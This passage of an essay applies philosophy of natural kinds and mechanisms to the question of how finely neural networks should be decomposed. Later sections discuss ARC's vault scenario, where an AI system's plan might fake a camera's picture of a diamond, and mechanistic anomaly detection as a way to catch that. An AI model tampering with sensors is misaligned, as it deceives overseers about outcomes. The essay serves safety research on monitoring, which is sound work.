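Two-way transfer can't sort processes into types by itself either. Rai and colleagues made eight variants of an entity-binding task, each with a question about a different position in a list of objects. In Llama, a circuit for one position, when tested on a neighbouring position, scored at most about 0.10 below that position's own circuit. But the circuit for the first position scored 0.52 on the eighth, against 0.91 for the eighth's own circuit, and the circuit for the eighth scored 0.79 on the first, against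 0.97. If neighbouring positions always involve the same type of process, then so do the first and the eighth, because a chain of neighbours links them. If the first and the eighth involve different types, the type must change between some pair of neighbours, but no pair differs enough to show where.

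## Is there one right grain, or does it depend on the purpose?

Counting two types of process in the list task requires drawing a boundary between them, and philosophers disagree about whether there could be a fact about where it belongs.

Realists think that systems have joints, divisions that exist regardless of what anyone wants to know. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts the atoms of uranium-238 with the atoms of all elements whose English names start with "b". Uranium-238 atoms share many properties, so we can learn about the rest by studying a few. Elements in the second group, such as beryllium and bromine, have little in common besides their first letter. The best argument for realism is that scientific categories help us predict events and build technologies, which would be a miracle if the categories didn't match real divisions.

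Conventionalists reply that categories can be useful without matching divisions in nature. American and British butchers cut up the same animal differently, and neither way is the uniquely correct one. Many sciences, too, could draw a line in several slightly different places, with no good reason to prefer one.

Pluralists hold that several grains are equally real and that which one we should use depends on the question we are asking. A chemist can usually treat all uranium as one kind, but a nuclear engineer has to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Neither is mistaken, and the two kinds of atom differ by three neutrons whatever our interests are. Pluralism is therefore compatible with realism, as Khalidi argues. The dispute is over whether our interests only determine which existing divisions we use or also help to create them.

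### Where Craver finds convention

Richard Boyd's theory seems to keep human interests out of deciding what counts as a kind. He proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. This gives a simple rule for the type grain problem. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) illustrates the rule with mental disorders. If schizophrenia turns out to have two kinds of mechanism behind it, we should split it into two disorders. If major and minor depression turn out to share one, we should lump them together.

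In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that we can't apply this rule without some convention. First, we have to decide which mechanism defines the kind. People acquire HIV in different ways, but the virus then attacks the immune system in much the same way. In late syphilis, one infection can damage different organs, so the cases count as one disease if we sort them by cause but several if we sort them by the damage.

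A realist can accept both sortings, since each follows a real causal difference. Someone who wants to prevent syphilis needs the first, and someone who has to treat a damaged heart needs the second. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) suggests the more radical step of dropping the mechanism from the definition of a kind. Up quarks all have the same charge and spin, perhaps because of a law of nature, with no mechanism keeping these properties together. For Slater, a kind needs only a cluster of properties stable enough to support inferences. Onishi and Serpico object that some inferences depend on what causes the cluster. A drug that cures one patient may do nothing for another who has the same symptoms from a different cause. They conclude that any satisfactory account of kinds must include human interests.

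Craver also thinks that whether two mechanisms are of the same type is partly a matter of convention, because the answer depends on how abstractly we describe them. His earlier work on memory is a good test of this. Craver (2004) discusses the patient H.M. in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*. Surgeons had removed the hippocampus from both sides of H.M.'s brain to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he couldn't retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Neuroscientists took this as strong evidence that memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds, with separate mechanisms.

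But a person's two kidneys can also fail separately, and nobody thinks there are two kinds of blood-filtering. According to Craver, separate breakdown justifies a split only if the mechanisms also differ in their surroundings or their history. The kidneys do the same job, whereas the two kinds of memory have different triggers and uses, since we pick up facts by hearing about them and skills by practising. Memory for skills also evolved earlier, and even sea slugs have a form of it.

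This is a strong reply on behalf of realism, because several independent differences between the two kinds of memory coincide, and anyone who looks will find them. It doesn't remove the choice of how much detail to include. No two kidneys are exactly alike, so counting them as one kind already means ignoring some differences. If we ignore enough, and describe memory only as "experience changes later behaviour", H.M.'s two kinds of memory become one kind as well. (By Craver's test, the language-model heads for verbatim and fuzzy copying look more like two kinds of memory than like two kidneys, since one set responds to exact words and the other to meaning.)

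A thing that contains separate mechanisms can also still be one thing. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued that the self is an illusion because different brain systems control what we see and how we reach. For example, when a disc looks bigger than it is because small circles surround it, our fingers still open to the right width to pick it up. Craver answers that a frog contains many distinct mechanisms and is still one frog. He suggests that discovering separate mechanisms can lead us to split an activity, such as remembering, without leading us to split an object.

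The one thing left to convention is where a mechanism ends. Craver holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and that a thing counts as a part only in relation to what the mechanism is for. Suppose a rat learns its way around a maze. Its eyes and legs are parts of the mechanism if we want to know how it finds the food, but its eyes only supply the input if we want to know how it stores a map.

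Realists can point out that we choose only the question. Once we have asked how the rat stores its map, experiments can show whether its legs matter. Khalidi argues more generally that a category can depend on our interests without being conventional, because we may be interested in finding out what divisions there are. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work just as well. Separating the isotopes of uranium isn't a convention for an engineer who needs a particular one, because leaving them mixed wouldn't work. We can therefore find out how much is convention by holding the purpose fixed and seeing whether anything is left to decide. In the worm experiments, biologists who had chosen to explain the retreat still had to decide where it began.

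### Quarter-neurons

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that philosophers of mechanisms leave much more than this undecided. Suppose we want to explain why a nerve cell releases a chemical signal at one end when it receives one at the other. The textbook answer is that the incoming molecules bind to channels in the cell's membrane, which open and let in sodium. This changes the voltage, which opens more channels further along, until calcium enters at the far end and the cell releases its own signal.

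We could divide the cell into quarters from one end to the other. The incoming signal changes the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases the outgoing signal. This account is true and describes organised parts that affect one another, but it seems a terrible explanation. Franklin-Hall asks what rule would exclude it.

Several proposed rules for finding the right grain fail because quarter-neurons satisfy them. We can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron with many different instruments, and we can disturb one quarter to change another. Quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability, since damaging a quarter affects what the whole cell does, and stimulating the whole cell affects what each quarter does.

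Requiring parts to be stable doesn't rule out a quarter-neuron, which reliably passes on the signal in almost any conditions in which the whole cell works. Its other properties may change, but they don't matter to the explanation. Requiring the most stable parts would rule out proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and leave us with the particles of physics. Biologists could use whatever parts their colleagues accept, but that doesn't explain why those parts are good ones. Franklin-Hall compares this approach to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

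A common answer to how much detail to give is to explain a mechanism by the parts one level below it. The same gap undermines this answer, because without a rule for what counts as a part, nobody can say what is one level below.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty. We could divide a 12-layer language model into four blocks of three layers. Ablating a block would usually damage the model's answers, and changing the input text would change the activity in every block. These experiments would show that the blocks matter, but not that they are worse units than attention heads.

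*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) tries to answer this challenge by arguing that good parts are those with a place in a robust network of explanations across the sciences. Sodium channels should do well by this standard because they also help to explain how muscles contract and why local anaesthetics work, whereas the second quarter of a neuron explains hardly anything else.

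This seems the right sort of answer, and it fits the realist idea that a good kind supports many generalisations. But a part can have more or fewer connections to other explanations, so the standard ranks parts without drawing a sharp line between good and bad ones. The ranking can also change with the question. Researchers who simulate how a signal travels along a nerve cell often divide the cell into short segments, which are good parts for that purpose.

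### Advice for taking networks apart

Williams and colleagues recommend pluralism about how to divide up a neural network. In their view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches the network's one true structure. The best division for controlling a model's output may not be the best for understanding how the model generalises or for detecting deception. They also advise researchers to study a model's behaviour more carefully, including unusual cases and how it breaks down, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

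This advice is still partly realist, because a division can support prediction and intervention only if it follows real causal differences. Many divisions are therefore bad for every purpose, such as those produced by feature absorption. But the advice doesn't help researchers choose between two divisions that support the same predictions. It also assumes that they can tell whether a division serves their purpose, which is difficult if the purpose is to detect deception.

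Some leading research teams now choose their grain by purpose too. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on decomposing models completely into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could soon improve safety and studies models at several levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside them. These are judgements about which work is most useful now, and they don't show that a complete decomposition is impossible or that there would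 be only one.

### A case where the purpose is fixed

Suppose an AI system has to protect a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each plan it considers, and picks a plan after which the camera should show the diamond. The system might predict this picture because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the mechanisms behind it differ, and we need to know which one led to it because we want to keep the diamond.

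The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has studied this kind of problem for years. In 2022 its founder, Paul Christiano, asked in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* whether a program could always tell such mechanisms apart without an impractical amount of computing. His hardest example comes from number theory.

Fermat's test is a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a smaller number $a$ at random, raise it to the power $n$, and divide by $n$. The number passes if the remainder is $a$:

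$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

For example, $2^7$ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But $2^9$ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails and can't be prime. Primes always pass, and trying a second value of $a$ rules out most of the other numbers that pass once.

However, 561 passes for every $a$, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. The reason is a theorem of Fermat's. If $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when we divide it by $p$. So if $a$ shares no factor with 561:

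1. $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, $a^{10}$ does on division by 11, and $a^{16}$ does on division by 17.
2. The numbers 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by each of the three primes, and therefore on division by 561.
3. Multiplying by $a$ once more shows that $a^{561}$ leaves a remainder of $a$, so 561 passes.

(Values of $a$ that do share a factor with 561 also pass this version of the test.)

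Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. In general, a number with no repeated prime factors passes for every $a$ exactly when $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. Primes and Carmichael numbers meet this condition for different reasons:

| $n$ | Prime factors $p$ | $p-1$ | $n-1$ | Why $p-1$ divides $n-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **563** | 563 | 562 | 562 | They are the same number |
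| **561** | 3, 11, 17 | 2, 10, 16 | 560 | 560 happens to be a multiple of all three |

"Passes Fermat's test" is a coarse type that covers two mechanisms. The camera's picture of the diamond is also a coarse type, covering both a safe diamond and a faked picture.

The example supports part of what pluralists say, because the right grain does depend on the purpose. Someone who only wants numbers that pass Fermat's test can treat 561 and 563 alike, but someone who needs a prime has to distinguish them. Once the purpose is to find a prime, the choice is no longer a matter of convention, because 561 isn't prime whatever anyone prefers. The diamond case is slightly less clear, since people might disagree about whether a chipped diamond counts as safe, though not about whether a fake picture of a diamond counts as a safe diamond.

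The coarse type is good enough for numbers picked at random, because Carmichael numbers are rare and a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But if we search for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, we may well get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches many plans for one with a good predicted picture may find one that involves tampering, even if tampering never occurred during the system's development.

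### A test can exist before anyone finds it

Primes and Carmichael numbers are easy to tell apart with the Rabin–Miller test, which checks the intermediate powers leading to Fermat's result. For $a = 2$ and $n = 561$, $2^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561. If we halve the exponent, $2^{280}$ also leaves 1, but if we halve it again, $2^{140}$ leaves 67. So the square of 67 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime.

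Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and nobody has an efficient way to tell them apart. He considered this weak evidence that an efficient test always exists, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so people can redraw the categories whenever someone proposes a counterexample. The type grain problem therefore makes the claim hard even to state, let alone prove.

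An efficient test is also useless to someone who can't find it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found, in the 1970s, an efficient test that also catches Carmichael numbers. Such tests look similar to Fermat's, but there is no obvious method for turning his test into one of them. Christiano worried that training might likewise produce a network that predicts the camera's pictures well, without giving anyone a way to learn the test that separates real pictures from fake ones.

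If a test exists but researchers haven't found it, better methods of studying the network might reveal it. If no efficient test exists, researchers can't tell which mechanism is behind a prediction, however well they understand the network in other respects. They would have to rely on something else, such as making the cameras harder to tamper with than the diamond is to protect. In 2022 Christiano estimated a perhaps 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms can be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

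### Looking for unusual mechanisms

ARC proposes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers first explain why a network produces good-looking results in training, then check whether the same explanation applies to each new result. If the camera showed the diamond in training because the diamond was there, a picture of the diamond produced in some other way should count as an anomaly, even if nobody has seen that kind of tampering before.

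This method needs a grain too. A network's activity is never exactly the same for two different inputs, so a very detailed explanation would make every new case an anomaly. A very broad one, such as "the network predicts consistent pictures", would also cover convincing fakes. Reliabilists face a similar choice between types with one member and types that include too much. The purpose narrows the choice, because the explanation has to separate real diamonds from fake pictures, but researchers have to choose the explanation before they have seen the fakes.

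Mathematicians often make good guesses about a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, said in an interview with Filan (2023) that he and his colleagues hoped a precise theory of such reasoning would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors trained to use a model's internal activity to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. Across many kinds of internal measurement and many scoring rules, detectors separated normal and anomalous cases well on some tasks, but no single detector was dependable on every task. The results show that internal activity can help flag anomalies. They don't show that a detector has found the difference in mechanism that matters, because a new topic or style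 of text can also change a model's activity.

ARC has since turned to the more concrete problem of estimating a network's average behaviour more accurately than one can by running it on random inputs (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues 2025, *Competing with sampling*). This would help with rare disasters, which might not occur in any sample. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a first success, for simple networks with random weights. The method estimates such a network's average output without running it, and for wide networks it is more accurate than random sampling. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

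This work avoids part of the grain problem, because researchers can estimate how often something happens without deciding how many mechanisms are responsible. But they still need a way to recognise bad outcomes, such as the "catastrophe detector" Neyman and colleagues describe, which classifies a model's outputs. If the detector labels a faked picture of the diamond as safe, even a perfect estimate of how often it will flag an output leaves out the thefts it misses.

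Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to fill that gap by checking whether results look good for the right reasons. In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He now lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but it is mostly on hold while they work on explaining why networks perform well. Winer also thinks studying a trained network may not be enough, and researchers may have to record its structure as training adds it.

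Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he again distinguishes whether an explanation exists from whether it can be found. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation, including the abilities of large language models, has a good explanation. But he thinks explaining what a network does is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network to do it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
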